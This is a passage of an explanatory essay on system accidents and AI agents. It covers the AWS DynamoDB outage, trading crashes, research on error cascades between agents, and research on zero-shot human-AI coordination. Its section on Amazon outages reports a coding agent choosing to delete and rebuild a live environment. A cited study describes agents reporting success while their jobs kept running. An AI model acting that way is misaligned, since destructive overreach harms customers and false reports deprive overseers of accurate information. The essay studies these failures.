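Shortly before midnight, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. When it started, it had confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force. While it kept retrying, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every entry. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main entry and, without repeating its check, replaced the new plan with its old one.

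Meanwhile, the second Enactor had started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The clean-up deleted the slow Enactor's plan, which was now the active one, and DynamoDB's entry lost all its addresses. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so a person had to repair it.

| Pacific time | What happened |
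|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear and new connections fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair engineers' own tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records, but AWS still can't start new virtual machines |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages servers |
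| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual machines start again, but many have no working network connection |
| 5:30 a.m. | Some customers' load balancers begin to drop connections |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects the load-balancer problem |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of load-balancer capacity |
| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual machines get their network settings at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovers |

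The engineers took 50 minutes to find the source and another 107 to finish the repair. The outage lasted 14 and a half hours, and more than four-fifths of that time came after the repair.

Much of the rest came from backlogs. AWS tracks its physical servers through *leases*, which a management program renews by checking on each server every few minutes. Those checks use DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. Virtual machines already running carried on, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that its attempts timed out and were queued again. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to cause further damage. Almost two hours later, they limited incoming work and restarted selected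 machines, which emptied the queues.

The new virtual machines then needed network settings, but the system that distributes these had its own backlog. Load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines and use health checks to remove any that stop working, put new machines into service before their settings had arrived. As a result, some healthy machines failed their checks, passed the next ones and failed again. The switching back and forth overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, which caused the automation to take capacity out of service in whole locations. Engineers ended the customers' connection errors by switching off this automatic removal and bringing all the healthy machines back.

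The outage also disabled some of the systems that people use to respond. AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own tools, and customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, which didn't trigger the bypass, and the site locked out legitimate users.

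The first stage fits Perrow's definition of a system accident well. Neither a slow Enactor nor a clean-up would normally have done harm. Engineers had foreseen that an old plan might overwrite a new one and had added a check against it, but they hadn't foreseen that the check could go out of date. The extra Enactors were also a safety measure, and with only one there would have been no race. Programmers can't predict which two of a system's many parts will collide just from knowing that races happen, though a critic could call this an ordinary bug because they have known about races in general for decades.

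Such accidents can also be rare, as Perrow expected. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant who put availability over five years at 99.95%, which means about 22 hours of downtime. This outage would account for around two-thirds of that.

The Planner and the Enactors were conventional programs, not AI agents. They followed fixed rules, and engineers could later reconstruct exactly what each had done. Even so, specialists with full access needed 50 minutes to find the fault. An agent that chooses its own steps would probably be harder to diagnose. It can also make the same mistake as the slow Enactor, for example by reading a file, working for ten minutes and then overwriting changes that another agent made in the meantime.

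### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 900 points in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the crash to a large automated sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's reconstruction.

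At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. (An E-mini is a bet on the level of the S&P 500 share index.) Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them. This raised the volume, which usually indicates plenty of buyers, without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

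A simplified calculation shows why such a rule is risky. If each contract the program sells changes hands *r* times within a minute, then

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (other trading + r × this minute's sales).

If *r* is 1, sales settle about 10% above the level that the other trading alone would produce. They settle 82% above that level if *r* is 5, and at ten times that level if *r* is 10. If *r* is above about 11, sales keep growing. These values are only illustrations, but they show how a rule that is harmless on a quiet day can become dangerous when contracts start to circulate.

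By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The firms that buy and resell within the day never held more than about 6,000 between them, so they couldn't absorb the sale. Buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and afterwards the price of the E-mini stabilised and began to recover. The damage had already spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

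The cause is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, pointed out that the fund's order made up less than 9% of trading while it ran. This is weak evidence that the program was not at fault, because it was designed to take a 9% share. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, describe a rival explanation from Nanex, a market-data firm, which blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in data feeds. Nanex also argued that the fund's program had only offered contracts to willing buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study that contradicts this last claim, finding that half of the program's orders were to sell at whatever price was available.

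Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of every account that traded the E-mini that day and on the three days before, and found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern during the crash as before it. A supervisor watching one of those firms might therefore have seen nothing unusual. The crash is a good example of unplanned interaction, but it fits Perrow's definition awkwardly, because the definition requires two or more failures and the only one that is easy to identify is a selling rule that ignored the price.

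### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital mishandled 212 small customer orders and lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight's order router, a program that splits large orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, still contained code for Power Peg, a feature the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether the feature still worked. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician did not install it on one of the eight servers.

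The switch activated Power Peg on that server. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, which kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

The firm had more time than that to notice the fault. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, its system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't stop the orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which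 made things worse because the switch now turned on Power Peg on those servers too.

At Knight, the old code, the reused switch and the missed server combined in a way that nobody at the firm expected, and the staff's failed remedy resembles the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island. But the loss was so large for a simpler reason. Knight had no firm-wide automatic control to stop orders beyond a set amount of capital, although SEC rules already required brokers to have such controls. The SEC also found that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode. By the standard Perrow applied to Bhopal, the accident was avoidable.

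### Price jumps too fast for people

Far smaller crashes are common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, roughly 14 per trading day. In each one, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), compares this speed with the roughly 0.65 seconds a chess grandmaster needs just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

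Johnson and colleagues argued that below about a second, machines compete with one another and the market behaves differently. In their model, each trader chooses a strategy based on the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) strategies. Very fast programs have time to process only a few movements. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 1,600 traders would average 100 to a strategy, and each group would buy or sell at the same moment. Doubling the number of traders would then double the typical price swing, but would raise it by only about 41% in a market with more strategies than traders. The data offer some support, since the sizes of the events followed a different statistical pattern once events shorter than a second were included.

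Golub and colleagues offered a simpler explanation after examining 5,140 of these events from four especially volatile months. They classed 68% as the result of *intermarket sweep orders*, which tell an exchange to trade immediately even if other exchanges have better prices. US rules protected only the best price at each exchange, so a large order could take that price everywhere and then trade at worse and worse prices on a single exchange. One trader could therefore cause a crash without any algorithms reacting to each other. Sweep orders can buy as well as sell, so they would produce both spikes and crashes. This answers Johnson and colleagues, who had argued against a regulatory cause because spikes were about as common as crashes.

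A more recent study also points away from interacting algorithms as the cause. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, using 100 heavily traded stocks for each year. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, during a surge of speculative buying. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the biggest price jumps came with little trading. They conclude that many events probably happen when traders, whether people or machines, cancel their orders and someone else's order reaches the gap this leaves. They didn't have full records of waiting orders, so they inferred the cancellations, and they don't rule out other causes.

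The objections weaken the theory of a separate machine world, but whatever causes these events, nobody can step in within 1.5 seconds to stop them. If the cause is usually a single large order, though, most of these events aren't system accidents, because anyone who knows the rules can predict what happens when an order is bigger than the supply at one exchange.

### Amazon's disputed AI outages

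The best-known outages linked to AI agents also happened at Amazon. Capacity, repeating a *Financial Times* report, describes at least two AWS outages in December 2025 that people familiar with the matter attributed to the company's own AI tools. In the worse one, engineers reportedly let Kiro, a coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, and the disruption lasted about 13 hours.

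AWS replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one of its two regions in mainland China, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Afterwards it required a second person's review for access to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible. Someone gave the agent too much access, and the agent used it destructively, much as at PocketOS. As AWS points out, a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But such an agent is meant to choose its own steps, so its choice to delete is also part of the explanation. On either account this was a component failure, because a deleted environment obviously stops working until someone rebuilds it.

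In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week, including a six-hour one that kept customers from checking out. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with the help of generative AI. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that AI-written code hadn't caused it. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If so, the agent, like the slow Enactor, relied on information that was no longer true. The engineer's part looks like automation bias. Amazon responded by requiring more reviews by senior engineers, which will help only if the reviewers check the advice against a source other than that wiki.

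### Errors that pass between AI agents

Neither of those incidents, as described, involved one AI agent setting off another. In experiments for *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers produced such chains by asking two agents to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The idea came from an earlier accident in which two agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and shut one down. Other requests led agents to start background jobs with no end condition and report success while the jobs kept running on the owner's server. In another attempt to start a loop, however, the agent recognised a sensible stopping point and finished.

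Ordinary programming can also trap an agent in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports on a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found such faults in 47. In one, a planning program kept asking a language model for a plan until it got one in the right format, with no limit on attempts. The scan could detect only the patterns its designers had specified, so the problem may be more common than the rate of under 1% suggests.

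An agent can also spread a mistake without a loop by accepting another agent's wrong answer as fact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a *cascading reliability failure*. It is more likely when all the agents run on the same model, because they share its blind spots. It is also more likely when they lose track of the overall goal and nobody checks their work against it. Using several agents does not by itself protect against errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that when agents work separately and never check one another, their errors go straight into the combined result.

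The mistake may come before the main work starts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs. In ten of them, all from teams with a managing agent, the manager had given its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that answered never saw the real question. A person could catch this with little effort by comparing the task the manager received with the one it passed on. Faults more often arose later, while an agent was carrying out its work (34 runs) or deciding what to do (24). In some runs, the agents repaired one error and then failed because of another they never corrected.

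Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested whether it is possible to predict how far an error will spread. They ran the same questions through teams of agents with and without a planted error, then compared each agent's inputs and outputs to estimate what share of an error it passes on. Their model multiplies these shares along each path through the team and adds the results.

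If each step removes 30% of an error, 49% is left after two steps in a row. But if the first agent sends its work to two others, and both report to a fourth, each path delivers 49%, so the fourth agent receives 98% of the original error. Sending work to more agents can therefore cancel out the benefit of their corrections, unless the last agent compares the versions instead of combining them.

Across six ways of organising a team, the model's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to choose which agent should receive extra evidence from a document search. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over teams with no search, while increasing the amount of text processed by 16%. That comparison alone doesn't show how much the choice of agent mattered,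 because the extra evidence might have helped whichever agent received it.

The teams ran on three Qwen models, all less capable than the best now available, and they answered questions instead of operating live systems. The method follows errors only along the connections that the designers drew. A wrong message sent along one of these connections is a linear interaction in Perrow's sense, and a supervisor can trace it. In live systems, agents that share files, databases or accounts can also affect one another without exchanging a message, as the two Enactors did when one deleted the plan that the other had just applied.

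## How agents learn to work with unfamiliar people

The two Enactors clashed because neither took account of what the other was doing. An agent that works alongside a person can fail in the same way. In a simulated kitchen, both may go to fetch a plate while a half-full pot still needs an onion. Two people would usually sort this out within seconds, even if they had just met. For an agent, the equivalent skill is *zero-shot coordination*, the ability to cooperate well with a partner it never met in training, without practising together first.

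In the formal version of the problem, two players act in the same environment and receive the same reward. If score(A, B) is the total reward that A and B can expect to earn together in one game, the agent should maximise

average of score(agent, partner) over the partners it might meet.

People can't provide the millions of steps of practice that such an agent needs, so developers train it mostly with substitutes for people. How well the agent then works with people depends on what it learned from those substitutes.

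### Self-play and the lever game

The easiest substitute for a human partner is a copy of the agent. In *self-play*, an agent learns by trial and error in games with copies of itself, so training maximises score(agent, agent). Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, which are all competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains that an agent gains an advantage when an opponent plays worse than it expected, but when a partner does so, it lowers the score they share. In one example, an agent chooses a path that would earn 8 points if its partner made the best move, but the partner makes a different move and they earn 1.

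Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that cooperating copies of an agent also see less variety than competing copies. Competing copies keep looking for ways to beat each other, while cooperating copies have no reason to try anything else once they have found something that works.

A simple game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how agents that coordinate well with their training partners can fail with unfamiliar ones. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two copies of an agent that train together will settle on one of the nine, say the fourth, and earn 1 every time. Another developer's copies might settle on the seventh.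 When independently trained agents play each other, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

The tenth lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one both players can pick out without agreeing on it first. It would still be better if it paid only 0.2. But self-play never settles on it, since copies that train together can always earn more with another lever. They end up with a private convention, which works only between players who developed it together.

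Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable under the rules, separately for each copy of the agent, so one copy's fourth lever may be the other's seventh. Training maximises the average of score(agent, φ(agent)) over all such relabellings φ. An agent that always pulls its fourth lever now scores 0.11 on average, even with its own copy, so it learns to pull the tenth instead.

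People can often do better than this, because they share a culture. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark as a place to meet. Other-play assumes that the players share no such clues.

### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is a standard test of whether agents have developed private conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and together build five stacks, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. They can tell a partner the colour or rank of the partner's cards, but hints are limited, and three wrongly played cards end the game. Players therefore have a reason to give hints a second meaning. For example, agents trained by self-play may use "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card" (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). Hu and colleagues found a pair of separately trained agents that disagreed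 about what a certain colour hint meant. One used it to mean "discard your first card", and the other understood it as "play your second card".

| Training method | Average score with a copy | Average score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

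The agents score almost the same when paired with copies of themselves, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not know that one of the agents was nearly useless with strangers.

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board-game club, who averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Yet the same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with separately trained agents of the same design. Playing well with unfamiliar machines therefore appears to be weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

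Other-play also needs a list of what is interchangeable. This list is easy to write for Hanabi, because swapping the colours doesn't change the game, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding such symmetries is computationally hard in general. They instead train a sequence of agents, each learning to respond to the one before it, and reach competitive scores without the list. In a hospital or a control room, hardly anything is interchangeable in the strict sense other-play requires.

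### Overcooked and the first tests with people

Most recent work uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues introduced as a test in 2019. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still, or press one button to pick things up and put them down. The kitchens are deliberately cramped. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the cooks have to circulate in the same direction or they block each other. In Counter Circuit, they do best by passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

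Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together and trained a model to imitate them. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with this model. An agent that had practised with a second imitation model, built from separate recordings, did considerably better with the first. The pattern was the same but weaker in tests with real people.

Recording people is slow and expensive. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents *fictitious co-play*, a method that avoids these recordings by first building a pool of partners (steps 1 and 2) and then training an agent to work with all of them (steps 3 and 4).

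1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play from different random starting points, so that they can arrive at different conventions.
2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts.
3. Freeze the partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent in games with partners drawn at random from the pool.

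The frozen partners can't adjust to the new agent, so it has to adjust to them. The agent did much worse when the training pool contained only finished experts, without the half-trained versions. The agent and an imitation of a person then delivered 4.7 soups per game, compared with 10.6 with the full pool. With an untrained partner, the figures were 1.0 and 8.6. In a study with 114 people, the agent trained with the full pool outscored agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of people, and participants preferred it.

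A pool of training partners that varies in skill and habit still leaves out a lot of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The agent trained by fictitious co-play still adds onions to the pot, which makes the soup worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) reports that the 25 players in its study followed several different conventions in the same kitchen, so an agent can't succeed just by learning a single human way to play.

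### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

All of these Overcooked agents learned one kitchen at a time. Jha and colleagues kept plain self-play but gave the agent a new kitchen in each game, from a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable layouts. They first tried the idea on a bare grid where two players must reach different green squares. Agents that always practise on the same grid adopt a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and two of them may have adopted opposite rules. If the squares and starting positions keep moving, no such rule works for long. Agents trained on changing grids scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955.

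Surprisingly, training in many kitchens also prepares an agent for new partners. Jha and colleagues suggest that varied layouts encourage agents to learn general habits, such as keeping out of the other player's way, rather than memorise routes. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored nothing in 100 new ones, even with partners trained by the same method.

They then had 80 people play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, two kitchens the new agent had never seen. It outscored fictitious co-play but not the leading single-kitchen method, E3T, which had trained in the kitchen used for the test. People still rated the new agent higher than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues think that its readiness to adapt may have lowered its score when the person's plan was poor. It is debatable whether a supervisor would want an agent to adapt so readily. Going along with a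 bad plan in the game means only a few soups fewer, but going along with a nurse's mistaken dose could harm a patient.

### Cross-Environment Co-Play

The next step was to vary both the kitchens and the partners. Jha's team had tried this with standard models and got poor results, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues made it work with a method called *Cross-Environment Co-Play*.

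It starts from evidence that changing the environment doesn't always prevent private conventions. In a foraging game, two players earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two places. Agents trained by Jha's method coped well when the places moved, but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the places and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained by the new method.

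In the first stage, several agents learn separately by self-play, each across a large range of generated kitchens. As in fictitious co-play, the developers save early, middle and late versions and freeze them. In the second stage, a new agent, the *cooperator*, practises with these partners in generated kitchens. If score(A, B, k) is the expected reward of A and B in kitchen k, the cooperator maximises

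average of score(cooperator, partner, k) over partners and kitchens − λ × prediction error.

The last term comes from an extra task, in which the cooperator predicts the next state of the kitchen at each step from what it has seen so far and the action it is about to take. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the cooperator gave to what happened, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. The constant λ sets how much this error counts compared with soup.

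The prediction task is useful because the partner causes half of what happens next. If the partner is standing at the pot with an onion, the cooperator can predict the pot's contents correctly only if it expects the partner to add the onion. To predict well, the network has to keep track of how this particular partner behaves. Agents trained without the task did clearly worse with unfamiliar partners.

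The researchers then looked for signs that the cooperator had learned to assess its partner's skill. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity could tell whether a partner came from early, middle or late in training more often than chance, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The cooperator also adjusted its play to the partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion while the upper pot needs one more and the nearer pot needs two. It usually uses the nearer pot if the partner is well trained, leaving the partner to fill the upper one, but with a poorly trained partner it tends to fill the upper pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking.

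Seventy-three people recruited online each played six games of 200 steps in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, one with each of six agents. The cooperator had not trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher with people than the other five agents, four of which had trained in the kitchen they played in. Participants rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. The players classified as late-stage partners also reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the correlation was weak.

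This is strong evidence that the combination beats either kind of variety alone, but weaker evidence that the method is the best available. The comparison left out E3T, which had scored highest with people in Jha's study. The explanation is also incomplete, because the researchers acknowledge that the network seems to register a partner's general skill more than specific intentions. The cooperator scored higher with people whose movements it predicted better, but this may be because skilled players are more predictable and also make more soup.

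### Blocked squares and remembered games

Another way to get varied training partners is to penalise each one for coming near a chosen state, such as standing in a particular square, as Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. The partner then has to find another way to make soup, perhaps by going round the kitchen in the other direction. Changing the penalised state produces a different partner, and the main agent practises with these partners as well as with copies of itself. If the chosen state is essential, such as picking up a plate, the partner becomes useless. The method therefore estimates how much each penalty lowers the score and gradually stops choosing the most damaging ones.

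The results for Coordination Ring show how well this works between machines:

| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 159 | 166 |
| Jha and colleagues' method | 203 | 175 |
| State blocking | 333 | 316 |

In a study in which 40 people played 60-second games in five kitchens, state blocking also had the highest scores in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per soup. But the comparison with Jha's method may be unfair. Kang and colleagues list five environments for that baseline, and if it trained on only five kitchens, it had almost none of the variety that is supposed to make it work.

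Nobody has compared state blocking with Cross-Environment Co-Play, and they suit different purposes. State blocking trains and tunes an agent for one kitchen in 30 million steps. Cross-Environment Co-Play needs 3 billion steps per agent, but the agent can then work in kitchens it wasn't trained on. A control room that stays the same for years is more like the single kitchen, while a robot that helps in people's homes is more like the agent that has to work in new ones.

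An agent can also go on adapting after training. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to choose each action based on a record of recent games with the current partner. The training data come from pairs of agents in which one has a hidden preference, such as avoiding dishes or standing still, and the other has learned the best response to it. The transformer learns to imitate the second agent's response to whichever preference the record shows. It can therefore adapt to a new partner from the record alone, without any change to the network itself.

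Thirty-six people each played eight consecutive games with each of four agents in one kitchen. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next-best agent, and half of them chose CooT as their favourite. The comparison didn't include fictitious co-play or Jha's method.

CooT starts with an empty record and, with simulated partners, kept improving for about 15 games, so it differs slightly from zero-shot coordination, which allows no practice. This may suit colleagues who share a routine job every day, but an operator who first meets an agent during an emergency can't give it 15 practice games. When researchers suddenly swapped one simulated partner for another, CooT took one to six games to recover. Remembering more than five games made it perform worse, probably because the older games no longer matched how the partner was playing.

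### When thinking takes too long

All of these agents react almost instantly because they are small networks trained for one game. An agent built on a large language model can draw on far more knowledge about people and kitchens, but it takes longer to respond. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this delay in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, using a harder version of Overcooked in which beef burns, orders expire and the game advances every quarter of a second. If a model takes ten seconds to choose an action, the game advances 40 steps in the meantime.

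In the first tests, language models chose each action directly. Small models answered quickly but seldom did anything useful. Some larger models made good choices too late, so they lost points for missed orders and finished with negative scores. Every model did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules.

Their system, *DPT-Agent*, combines the two. It is named after dual process theory, a psychological account of fast intuition and slow reasoning. The fast process is a set of rules that picks the next job, such as preparing an ingredient or serving a burger, and a route planner that carries it out. This process never waits for the language model. Meanwhile, the slow process reads the history of the game, writes down what the human partner seems to prefer, and revises a list of guidelines for the agent's own behaviour. The language model uses these notes to write short pieces of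 code that change the rules.

DPT-Agent helped slow models most. When OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting worked with simple programmed partners, it scored about −40 with two existing frameworks and contributed nothing to the cooking. It scored 55 with DPT-Agent.

The advantage with people was less clear. The researchers recruited 71 students and kept 68 valid results from two kitchens. Players averaged 112 points with DPT-Agent in the first kitchen and 161 in the second, compared with 99 and 120 with the better of two rival frameworks. The difference in the first kitchen is small given the number of players. The rivals also had the same fast rules, so any advantage came from how DPT-Agent's slow process worked. Removing the notes about the human partner lowered scores by only eight or nine points, which could be chance, and people in the second kitchen preferred the version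 without the notes. The researchers suggest that these players liked a partner that did more of the work.

Much more capable models have appeared since, so these scores are out of date. The trade-off remains, because even a faster model can usually choose better if it thinks for longer. Splitting the work also means that the fast process may act on an outdated conclusion, because the kitchen can change after the slow process reaches it. But a fast process made of explicit rules is easier to supervise than a neural network, because someone can read the rules and forbid some of them in advance.

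### From kitchens to control rooms

Cooking games are better for identifying agents that aren't ready to work with people than for confirming that an agent is ready. In Overcooked, both players see the whole kitchen and want the same thing, and little is at stake. An agent that can't cooperate with a stranger there is unlikely to manage on a hospital ward. But a good score is only weak evidence that an agent would manage on the ward, where a nurse and an agent have different information and the nurse has to balance one patient's needs against another's.

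The person's role also differs, because the human player is a second cook, while the operator of a power grid is responsible for what the agent does. None of these experiments measured whether a player could notice that the agent had gone wrong and stop it. The agents all worked as intended, but operators are most needed when an agent doesn't. An agent that works smoothly with its partner might even be harder to supervise, if people stop watching it because it never gets in their way.

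Average scores hide the failures that matter most in such places. An agent that delivers ten soups in each of 99 games and burns down the kitchen in the hundredth averages 9.9, so it scores higher than one that safely delivers nine every time. The experiments are also too short to reveal rare failures. If something goes badly wrong in 1% of games, there is only about an even chance of seeing at least one case in 73 games, and a 95% chance takes about 300. Some recent work doesn't involve people at all. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) reports results with simulated partners and with models trained on recordings of people.

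Operators may need zero-shot coordination even after years of training on a plant, because an agent may change overnight when its developer updates the model. An operator who has learned when the old version slows down or asks a question may find that the new one behaves differently. Temporary nurses and engineers called in from another site are in a similar position. Language should help, because an agent that can talk can announce which way it is going round the ring, which the six actions in the basic version of Overcooked don't allow. But people have to listen to such messages while doing something else.

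A more informative test would put working operators in a realistic simulator with an agent they hadn't met, and give each of them information the other lacked. The researchers would plant a few faults without warning, some in the plant and some in the agent, and replace either the operator or the agent's model halfway through. They would record how often the operator noticed the agent's mistakes, whether the operator took over within the time budget, and how bad the worst runs were. They would need to run the same faults with the operator working alone and with a human colleague, since otherwise a good result might only mean that the faults were easy. (Whether the agent asks for help at the right moment needs a test of its own.)

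Such a test should also measure how well the operator can predict the agent. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured how accurately their agent predicted people's movements, but to learn how well people could predict the agent, they only asked whether it had seemed consistent. Researchers could pause the simulator at random moments and ask the operator what the agent is about to do and why. An operator who usually answers correctly has a chance of noticing when the agent does something it shouldn't.

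## Deciding when an agent should act, ask or hand over

An agent that stays out of its partner's way can still order the wrong ingredients because it didn't ask. It also has to judge which decisions it can make alone, which depends on what the person knows, wants and has time to answer.

### Common ground

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes what people need to work together. They agree, usually without saying so, to pursue shared goals and to warn the others if they are dropping out. They can predict each other well enough to plan their own actions. Each person is *directable*, meaning the others can change what they do as conditions change. They maintain *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

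Putting information where everyone can see it doesn't make it common ground. In an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander still called a staff member to make sure that person had seen it, because the display didn't show who had noticed. An agent's log doesn't show who has read it either.

These requirements can conflict. An agent that keeps adapting to its operator may become harder to predict, which is a drawback of the adaptable cooking agents. Warnings are also hard to time. Klein and colleagues point out that an alarm with a fixed threshold usually goes off too early or too late.

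*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns these ideas into a design method. Designers work out what each party lacks for a task and how the other could supply it, then check what new needs this creates. For example, a guide dog makes up for a blind person's lack of sight, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. The designers support each relationship through observability, predictability and directability. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) explains observability as being able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability as being able to redirect it fluently.

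Suppose an agent is booking a trip. The traveller has no time to compare flights, and the agent doesn't know which meetings can move. The traveller should be able to see which flights the agent is considering, know that it won't pay without asking first, and switch it to trains halfway through without starting again.

### When a question is worth asking

*Adjustable autonomy* means that a system varies how much it decides for itself, and hands a decision to a person when that seems worthwhile. In its simplest form, the agent should ask if

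(chance that the agent is wrong − chance that the decision is wrong after asking) × cost of a mistake > cost of interruption + cost of delay.

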